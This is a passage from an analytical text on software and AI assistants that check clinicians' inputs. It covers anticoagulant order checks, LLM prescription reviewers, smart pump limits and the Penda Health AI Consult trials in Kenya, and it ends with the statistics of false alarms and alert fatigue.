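A Korean study published in September 2026 did look for missed errors. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Too high a dose can cause serious bleeding, and too low a dose can allow a stroke. The right dose depends on the patient's age, weight and kidney function.

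The assistant checks orders against 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 rules about interactions with other drugs. It also uses a model trained on 75,200 past orders to predict whether a pharmacist would intervene. An order that breaks a rule gets a risk of 1, and any other order gets the probability that the model predicts. The software collects new orders every hour and shows pharmacists the suspicious ones, with the reason for each warning.

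To find the misses, at least two pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant order on the test days, including those that had triggered no warning. This took so much work that each test lasted only one to five days.

| Hospital | Orders | Orders with a warning | Orders that needed intervention | Share of warnings that needed intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, where the team developed the system | 466 | 88 | 12 | 14% |
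| B | 966 | 310 | 82 | 26% |
| C, first test | 417 | 117 | 22 | 19% |
| C, second test | 31 | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The assistant flagged all 120 orders that needed intervention, although a system that misses 3% of errors could also catch 120 in a row by chance. It did this partly by flagging 28% of all orders, and about three-quarters of those it flagged needed no intervention. MedAware flagged only 0.4% of orders on the Israeli ward, but that figure covers all kinds of drugs.

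Jeong and colleagues accept this many warnings because the assistant sends them to pharmacists, who have to review the orders anyway, instead of interrupting doctors with them. They cite a study of another system, PharmaCheck, in which 20% of the software's warnings led to an intervention. After pharmacists filtered the warnings, the figure rose to 71%.

In the study's pilot tests, 13% of the warnings were wrong because of ordinary software faults. For example, the assistant retrieved an outdated laboratory result or miscalculated how long the treatment had lasted. The team revised nine rules and added six. At hospital B, missing laboratory results probably explain why the learned model produced an unusually large share of the warnings. Such a warning may still be useful if it reveals that nobody has been testing the patient's blood.

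The pharmacists' judgement is the standard here, so an error that both reviewers missed would count as a correct order. Opinions also vary about what needs intervention. At hospital A, pharmacists intervened in 1.1% of anticoagulant orders during routine work in 2020, but the intensive review in 2024 found problems in 2.6%. Routine records used to train a model may therefore leave many errors unmarked.

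### Language models as prescription reviewers

Research on LLMs has grown quickly since the period Hêche and colleagues reviewed, and some of it now uses real patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM-based system on the medication of 277 patients of Britain's National Health Service. A clinician found that 206 of them had a significant problem requiring intervention.

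The system flagged all 206 of these patients, but also 12 of the 71 who had no such problem (17%). Its explanations were less reliable, identifying every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients (59%) and only some of the problems in the other 85. A doctor who trusted the explanation might fix one problem and overlook another.

About 95% of the flagged patients had a problem, but so did three-quarters of all patients in the test. If only 5% of patients had a problem, then at the same accuracy only about 24% of the warnings would be right. The system also reviewed everything a patient was taking, which is a different task from checking each order as a doctor enters it.

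*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, published in 2025, compared how well an LLM, pharmacists, and pharmacists working with the LLM found errors in patient cases. The researchers wrote 40 cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 errors in total, and gave the LLM a way to look up relevant reference material.

Pharmacists working with the LLM did best, but they found only 61% of the errors, and 43% of their objections were wrong. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists working alone. This suggests that an LLM can help even when it is a poor checker by itself. The cases were invented, though, and a pharmacist who knows that a case is part of a test may read it more carefully than one of dozens of orders in a normal workday.

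*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a 2026 study of models that run on a hospital's own computers, also concludes from earlier work that LLMs don't yet match pharmacists' expertise. It cites a study in which an LLM and a physician together found more errors than either did alone.

Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Doubao on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. The prescriptions covered ten specialties and contained 270 items to assess, each with an official answer. These answers make the models easy to compare, but competition questions are meant to test knowledge of errors, so they can't show how often a model would object to ordinary prescriptions.

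*Human-Level and Beyond* criticizes existing tests for mostly scoring answers as right or wrong, which hides the kinds of error that each model tends to miss. In the NHS study, scoring only whether the system flagged the patient would have given it 100% for the patients with problems and hidden the incomplete explanations. None of these scores measures the effect on patients. Studies of AI Consult, an LLM that checks clinicians' decisions, have tried to measure it.

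### Limits on infusion pumps

After a doctor orders a drug, a nurse often has to program a pump to deliver it into a vein. Early pumps accepted any rate in millilitres per hour. Modern "smart" pumps contain a drug library, a list of drugs that the hospital has approved for use with the pump. According to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, each entry can specify the drug's concentration, its safe range of doses and how long the infusion should last. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose or rate, and the pump compares that value with the drug's limits.

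*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* explains the two kinds of limit. If the nurse exceeds a soft limit, the pump gives a warning, which the nurse can override by confirming the setting. If the nurse exceeds a hard limit, they must either reprogram the infusion or run it without the library's checks. Soft limits therefore work like a checking assistant, while hard limits are closer to interlocks, though imperfect ones because the nurse can bypass them by leaving the library.

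Suppose a patient needs drug A at 5 millilitres an hour. In the library, drug A has a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 20. Drug B, which nurses normally run at about 50, has a soft limit of 150.

| What the nurse enters | What the pump does |
| --- | --- |
| Drug A at 15 | Warns, but lets the nurse continue |
| Drug A at 50 | Refuses the setting |
| Drug A at 8 | Accepts it without a warning |
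| Drug B at 50, with drug A in the bag | Accepts it without a warning |

The last error is especially dangerous because choosing the wrong drug also selects the wrong limits. The pump can't analyse the liquid in the bag, so it accepts a rate that is normal for drug B but ten times too high for the drug it is delivering.

An error in the patient's weight can also pass both limits. If a child weighs 66 pounds, or 30 kilograms, and the nurse enters 66 kilograms, the pump will deliver 2.2 times the intended dose, but the dose per kilogram on the screen will still look normal. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a 2026 report of an expert panel's views, notes that pumps also rely on the nurse to connect the infusion to the right patient.

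Some pumps also warn when the rate changes by a large amount in one step. This can catch a slip that stays within the limits, such as changing a running infusion from 1 to 10 when the nurse meant 1.0. But a patient who suddenly deteriorates may need a large change immediately, so nurses have to be able to override the warning.

The limits haven't eliminated errors. The expert panel's report cites a 2013 review in which 48 to 53% of intravenous doses involved an administration error, including doses given at the wrong time. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* mentions a study that found errors in 60% of infusions. Both figures cover much more than wrong settings. The 60% figure, for example, includes incomplete labels and infusions that nurses ran without the drug library.

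A hospital could catch more programming errors by comparing the pump's settings with the doctor's order. This would reveal both the 8 entered for 5 and the wrong choice of drug, even though each setting is acceptable by itself. The software would have to allow for legitimate differences, because doctors often let nurses adjust a rate as the patient responds. The comparison would not catch a mistake in the order itself.

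A learned check might also use the patient's diagnosis, recent blood pressure and other infusions to judge whether a setting makes sense. The expert panel discussed uses of AI in pumps as theoretical, and none of the 22 studies in the review by Hêche and colleagues tested software that checks the settings nurses enter. Drug libraries with fixed limits remain the established technology. In 2018, 89.5% of US hospitals reported using smart pumps.

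### Cameras that check syringes and vials

Anaesthetists often prepare drugs themselves during an operation, without a pharmacist or a second person to check. One danger is a vial swap, in which the anaesthetist fills a syringe labelled for one drug from a vial of another. Another is a syringe swap, in which they fill the syringes correctly but pick up the wrong one. Order-checking software can't detect either error, because the order itself may be correct.

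In 2024, Justin Chan and colleagues in Seattle tested a wearable camera designed to detect vial swaps before the patient receives the drug. A neural network finds the syringe and vial in the video and identifies the drugs, then a simple rule checks whether they match. Like the comparison of spoken and typed instructions, this compares two records of the same intention, but here the records are the labels on the syringe and vial.

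Hêche and colleagues used video recorded by anaesthesia staff at more than one site. They report that the system caught 99% of the swaps in a test set of 418 samples and correctly accepted 98% of the matching pairs. These are excellent results for a difficult visual task, since a hand may cover part of a label and many vials look alike.

Even so, if one draw in 1,000 involved a swap, only about one warning in 21 would be right. That may be acceptable because an anaesthetist can check a label in a couple of seconds, but a false alarm at a critical moment could be a dangerous distraction.

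The published figures measure how accurately the software recognizes swaps, not whether its warnings lead anaesthetists to make fewer swaps. Hêche and colleagues regard systems that detect drug administration errors as experimental prototypes because researchers have mostly tested them in controlled or simulated environments. They call for studies in more realistic conditions that measure how many warnings staff receive and how staff respond.

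### Comparing radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy plan contains many more numbers than a drug order. It specifies the radiation dose for each session, the number of sessions, the energy and direction of each beam, the shape of the treated area, and how long the beam stays on. Staff usually use the same plan for many sessions, so one wrong number can affect treatment for weeks.

Software can check a new radiotherapy plan by comparing it with past plans for patients with the same type of cancer in the same part of the body and the same aim of treatment. This is outlier detection again, with the diagnosis and aim of treatment as the context.

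In radiotherapy, values that are ordinary on their own can also form an unusual combination. A single session of 8 gray (the unit of radiation dose) is a common way to relieve pain from cancer that has spread to a bone. After surgery for breast cancer, patients often receive 15 sessions of about 2.7 gray. A plan for 15 sessions of 8 gray should stand out.

A series of overdoses in Panama shows how such a comparison might help. The National Oncology Institute in Panama City used planning software that accepted at most four shielding blocks, pieces of metal that protect healthy tissue from the beam. Doctors wanted to use five for some patients. In August 2000, staff began entering several blocks as if they were one to get around the limit.

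Depending on how staff entered the outline, the software could miscalculate the effect of the blocks. It then produced treatment times about twice the correct length and gave no warning. Staff used these times on 28 patients before discovering the problem in 2001. Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed at least five deaths to the overdoses.

The staff meant to enter the blocks this way, so asking them to confirm the entry probably wouldn't have helped much. The software could have rejected an outline it couldn't interpret correctly. Comparing the plan with past ones could also have caught the error, because a doubled treatment time should look unusual next to the times for similar patients. An independent calculation of the time, even by hand, would have exposed it too.

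However, if the institute had kept updating such a model with recent treatments, the doubled times would gradually have come to look normal. Staff can reduce this risk by training the model only on plans they have independently checked.

Some serious errors also leave the numbers looking normal. A plan to treat the left breast may closely resemble hundreds of past plans, even if the patient's tumour is in the right breast. The software would have to compare the plan with the patient's scans and pathology report to catch this error.

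## Do patients fare better when an AI checks clinicians' decisions?

A warning helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it and the error would otherwise have harmed the patient. The best evidence comes from two 2025 studies of AI Consult, an LLM-based assistant that Penda Health developed for its clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Both studies compared clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't. Physicians who reviewed the records found fewer errors where clinicians had the assistant, but neither study found a clear benefit to patients.

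Penda's 16 clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers see most of the patients. They have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, and they often have no specialist to consult.

### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it in January 2025 to check every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the new version works:

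1. The clinician fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on to another.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions summarize Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practices, and give examples of good responses.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
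4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it. If they change it, the software checks it again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anaemia. The clinician had recorded only bacterial tonsillitis. The copilot, AI Consult, flagged the unexplained result, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Limits on individual fields would not have caught the omission, because the test result was accurate and tonsillitis was a plausible diagnosis.

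### What Penda learned about timing and thresholds

Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often told the patient the next steps and found it awkward to change them. So the software now checks each field as the clinician leaves it.

The AI's feedback still came too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit, since the patient might already have collected the drug. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit, which was a major change for some. The software also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda discovered this only by watching clinicians at work, and then rewrote the code to make it faster.

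Penda set the thresholds mainly by giving GPT-4o examples of what should trigger each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, triggered a red warning because so many later decisions depend on them. Early versions also gave red warnings about gaps in the patient's medical history. These warnings were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change how they worked too drastically to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also had to deal with warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, because its clinicians don't routinely take them.

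The green tick turned out to be useful too. Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way.

### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software ran in shadow mode for the other half. Each visit counted towards the group of the clinician who handled it, and the study left out visits that involved clinicians from both groups. The final groups had 57 clinicians with the assistant and 49 without it.

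The study's headline total of 39,849 visits is probably a typing error. Korom and colleagues' table lists 20,589 visits with the assistant and 18,990 without it, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives the first figure as 20,859, with two digits transposed, which brings the sum to 39,849.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians didn't know about AI Consult or which group a visit came from. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, and clinicians had a month to get used to the assistant before then.

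| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the history and examining the patient | About 28% | About 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | About 35% | About 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | About 57% | About 50% | 13% |

The percentages of visits are worked out from the relative reductions and the study's estimate of how many errors AI Consult would prevent in a year.

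Two physicians rated about a quarter of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference between groups harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created this one.

A more serious concern is that the physicians rated the notes without seeing the care. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the assistant and 490 without it. If two clinicians examined a patient equally well but the software prompted only one of them to write down the findings, that clinician would get a better score.

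The 13% reduction in treatment errors is the combined effect of the software and coaching. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then had respected colleagues encourage the use of AI Consult. It also told each clinician who had the assistant how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in their group, but stayed at about 40% in the shadow-mode group.

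Clinicians with the assistant also triggered fewer red warnings over time. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one section was red fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while in the other group it stayed between 45 and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common errors. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. A second set of ratings, by the LLM GPT-4.1, gives a hint of this. For the same kinds of error, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may rate notes more highly if they were written with another LLM's feedback.

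### What happened to the patients in the first study

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Among those it reached, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients.

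Patients' reports are also a poor guide to whether treatment was right. When the physicians judged that a clinician had prescribed inappropriate medication, 8% of patients sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% when all the medication was appropriate. Some patients were probably satisfied because they got a drug they wanted but didn't need.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI Consult group. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician didn't have the assistant. The software was running in shadow mode, so the clinician never saw the several red warnings it produced. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level, whose clinician had the assistant. The software recommended oxygen, but its red warnings weren't appearing reliably in that first month, and it is unclear whether the clinician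 saw them. Penda judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the warnings. It found no case in which the software's advice caused harm.

Nearly all the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so a more independent test was important.

### The second study

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the health charity PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial itself. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

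The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 were in the main analysis. It measured treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Two physicians independently judged each reported event.

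Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The ratio of the odds with AI Consult to the odds without it is 1.08 from the raw counts, which is slightly worse with the assistant, but 0.77 after adjustment, which favours the assistant. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a difference in either direction.

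### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The adjusted figure comes from a model of this form:

log(odds of failure) = a + b × assistant + clinic effect + clinician effect

"Assistant" is 1 for patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 0 for the others. The adjusted odds ratio is e^b. The clinic effect gives each clinic its own baseline risk, so the estimate comes mainly from comparing patients at the same clinic.

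The patients with and without AI Consult came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult but only 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the patients with it and 13% of those without. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI Consult, the tool would look worse in the raw totals even if it helped at every clinic.

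An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with the assistant | Failures without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with high-risk patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with low-risk patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The assistant cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the assistant because most of the patients whose clinicians use it are at the high-risk clinic.

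Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The uneven mix of clinics is the most likely reason, but a few clinicians with unusually many failures could also have contributed. The estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjustment; before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with the tool, AI Consult. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjusted figure is the better one to use, as long as readers remember how uncertain it is.

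### Better records and partly followed advice

As in the first study, the records received better ratings with AI Consult. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan.

Specific decisions improved less. Clinicians with the assistant were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or to avoid unnecessary malaria drugs, although both comparisons involved few patients. They diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM.

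The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and didn't follow it in 23.2%.

The reviewers judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. At least 289 of these 716 responses followed the advice in part, because only 427 responses followed or rejected it fully. The reviewers apparently often thought that clinicians should have followed more of the software's advice.

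Clinicians don't always reject the AI's bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request feedback. The LLM gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final record. Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from the same version had found no harmful ones. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards.

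### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

The trial found no clear benefit partly because treatment failures were rare. The researchers designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. In the first study, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by about 15%. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, from 2% to 1.7%, a trial with similar assumptions would need roughly 100,000 patients to detect the change reliably. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. AI Consult therefore probably doesn't halve treatment failures, but the trial can't rule out a smaller, worthwhile benefit.

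That doesn't explain why failures were so rare when errors were so common. In the first study, physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits, yet only about 4% of patients said they weren't better after eight days. Most of these errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed within that time. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Unnecessary antibiotics can also harm other people by helping resistant bacteria spread, but neither study measured that.

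Fourteen days of follow-up may also be too short to show a benefit, since untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke. But clinicians with AI Consult didn't diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often, so longer follow-up probably wouldn't have shown a benefit for patients with that condition.

Clinicians followed only some of AI Consult's advice, which must have limited what it could achieve. This alone doesn't explain why the records improved and patients' health didn't, because ignoring advice should limit both improvements. It would explain the difference if clinicians mostly followed the easy advice, such as adding a detail to the notes, and neglected advice that mattered more to the patient.

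The remaining possibility is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. A trial of a similar tool in Nigeria had a design that could test this.

### When the reviewer has met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports on 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after receiving comments from an LLM. A physician examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. Because of an early software fault, the ratings cover only about 450 of the patients.

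The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted necessary medication 2.5 percentage points less often but included more tests of little use.

Academic physicians who had never met the patients also rated the plans for 59 of them, using the written records. The researchers chose these 59 because the clinic's physician had seen a serious risk of harm or a large difference between the two plans.

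| Change in the share of plans with the problem | Academic physicians | Physicians who had met the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

Every change that the academic physicians found was statistically significant, and none of the others were. This is a reason for caution about the AI Consult results, because reviewers in both Kenyan studies also judged clinicians' decisions from records. The academic physicians may still have been right, however. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics had more training and may have given more weight to future risks.

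Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on opinion. After the LLM's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. They missed about as many cases of all three conditions as before.

The LLM made nearly four recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choice as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. But this LLM commented on every plan, while AI Consult interrupts only for serious problems, so the LLM's advice may have been less useful on average. The trial also couldn't measure effects on patients' health, because nobody used the health workers' plans to treat them.

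Abaluck and colleagues found that the share of plans with the most severe expected harm was about one percentage point lower with the AI, although this could be chance. If such tools help mainly in a few serious cases, an average over all patients will hardly change. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described one such case to Michigan Public. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold, until a yellow warning about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, a 14-day follow-up might well have counted the visit as a success.

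## How many false alarms will operators put up with?

Checking assistants tend to give far more false alarms than correct warnings, because nearly all inputs are right. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is wrong, and that an assistant catches 90% of wrong inputs and flags only 1% of right ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it gives 90 warnings about the 100 wrong ones and 999 about the 99,900 right ones. Only about 8% of its warnings concern a real error. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

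positive predictive value = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all inputs that are wrong), c is the share of wrong inputs that the assistant catches, and f is the share of correct inputs that it flags.

Catching more errors hardly raises the figure. Even an assistant that caught all 100 would have a positive predictive value of only 9%. Reducing f works much better:

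| Share of right inputs flagged | False alarms | Correct warnings | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

For half of its warnings to be correct, the assistant must therefore flag fewer than one in 1,000 correct inputs. At the original rate of 1%, a doctor who enters 50 orders a day would see a warning about every two days, but a correct warning only about once every 22 working days.

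### When a warning is worth giving

A low positive predictive value can still be acceptable if checking an input is cheap and an error would be disastrous. Let p be the probability that an input is wrong, F the cost of a needless warning, and M the harm that a heeded warning averts. A warning has an expected benefit of p × M and an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is worth giving if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

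If a false alarm wastes 10 seconds of the operator's time, and a heeded warning prevents harm as bad as losing 990 seconds, the assistant should warn whenever the chance that an input is mistaken exceeds 1%. This rule applies to each warning separately. Even if 8% of an assistant's warnings are right, some may have only a 0.1% chance of being right, and its designers should remove those.

The 10 seconds is only part of F, because a false alarm also makes the operator less likely to heed later warnings. If each false alarm lowers the chance that the operator heeds each of the next 20 correct warnings by 0.1 percentage points, F grows by about 20 seconds and the threshold rises from 1% to nearly 3%. F also grows as false alarms accumulate. The first may do little damage to the operator's trust, but an operator who has seen twenty in a row has good reason to expect another. Warning also becomes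 less useful as the operator ignores more warnings. If the operator now heeds only half of them, the threshold rises to almost 6%.

In medicine, false alarms can harm patients. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a warning that made it hard for doctors to order warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the warning had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

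The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the operator has time to investigate. In the preprint *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Venger and Dozortsev (2023) simulated operators who receive imperfect warnings of a disaster at an industrial plant. The operators can carry on, stop the process, which is expensive, or pay less to gather more information. The best strategy depended on how often the AI gave false alarms or missed real threats, and on how quickly the danger developed, since gathering information is useless if the disaster arrives first.

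### The "cry wolf" effect

Psychologists use the term "cry wolf" for the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues had people do a tracking task on a computer while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

An operator who did the same with the assistant in the first example would act on about 8% of its warnings. If they couldn't tell which ones were correct, they would fix only about seven of the 90 errors the assistant caught. In practice, operators can often tell by looking at the input again, which may not be possible with laboratory alarms.

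This may explain why a study of working air traffic controllers found no such effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. These were process alarms, and the controllers could see the traffic for themselves. A nurse who gets an unexplained warning about a dose may have much less information for judging whether it is correct.

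Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is treating the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. One might expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance. If so, an operator could dismiss most of an assistant's warnings and still feel reassured when it gives none. Venger and Dozortsev's model has a separate setting for reliance. At one extreme, the operator never stops the process without a signal from the AI, and at the other, the operator behaves the same with or without a signal.

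Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms or misses do more damage. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and a system to monitor with an imperfect aid. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance, and an aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, concludes that misses do enough harm to justify more false alarms. A ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

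Both results come from tasks where the events to detect were much more common than input errors are in most workplaces. The assistant in the first example gives about 100 false alarms for every error it misses (999 to ten), so the cockpit study offers little support for such a system.

### Is an unreliable assistant worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that an automated aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be useful, and that people perform worse with a less reliable aid than with none. They combined studies in which people could see all the information the aid used, knew that the aid made errors, and had also done the task without it.

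Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time might help or hurt.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley later tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid didn't. This supports the idea that an aid needs a minimum reliability to help, though an aid that fails to help isn't necessarily harmful.

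The 70% figure is hard to apply to checking assistants because "reliability" here means the share of all judgements that are right, including every time the software correctly gives no warning. By this measure, the assistant in the first example is 99% reliable even though 92% of its warnings are false, and software that never gave a warning would be 99.9% reliable.

Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, which predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below 39% when they counted none. Positive predictive value avoids the problem, but they found no statistically reliable relationship between it and the benefit to the operator. The laboratory studies therefore don't provide a minimum positive predictive value for designers to aim for.

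### What overrides in hospitals mean

Hospitals have the most evidence on how people treat warnings at work, because their ordering software records each override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication warnings, depending on the study. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of overrides reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

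*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia whose software gave 4.4 million warnings for 5.1 million prescribed drugs. Inpatient orders triggered more than three warnings per drug. Clinicians overrode 95% of all warnings.

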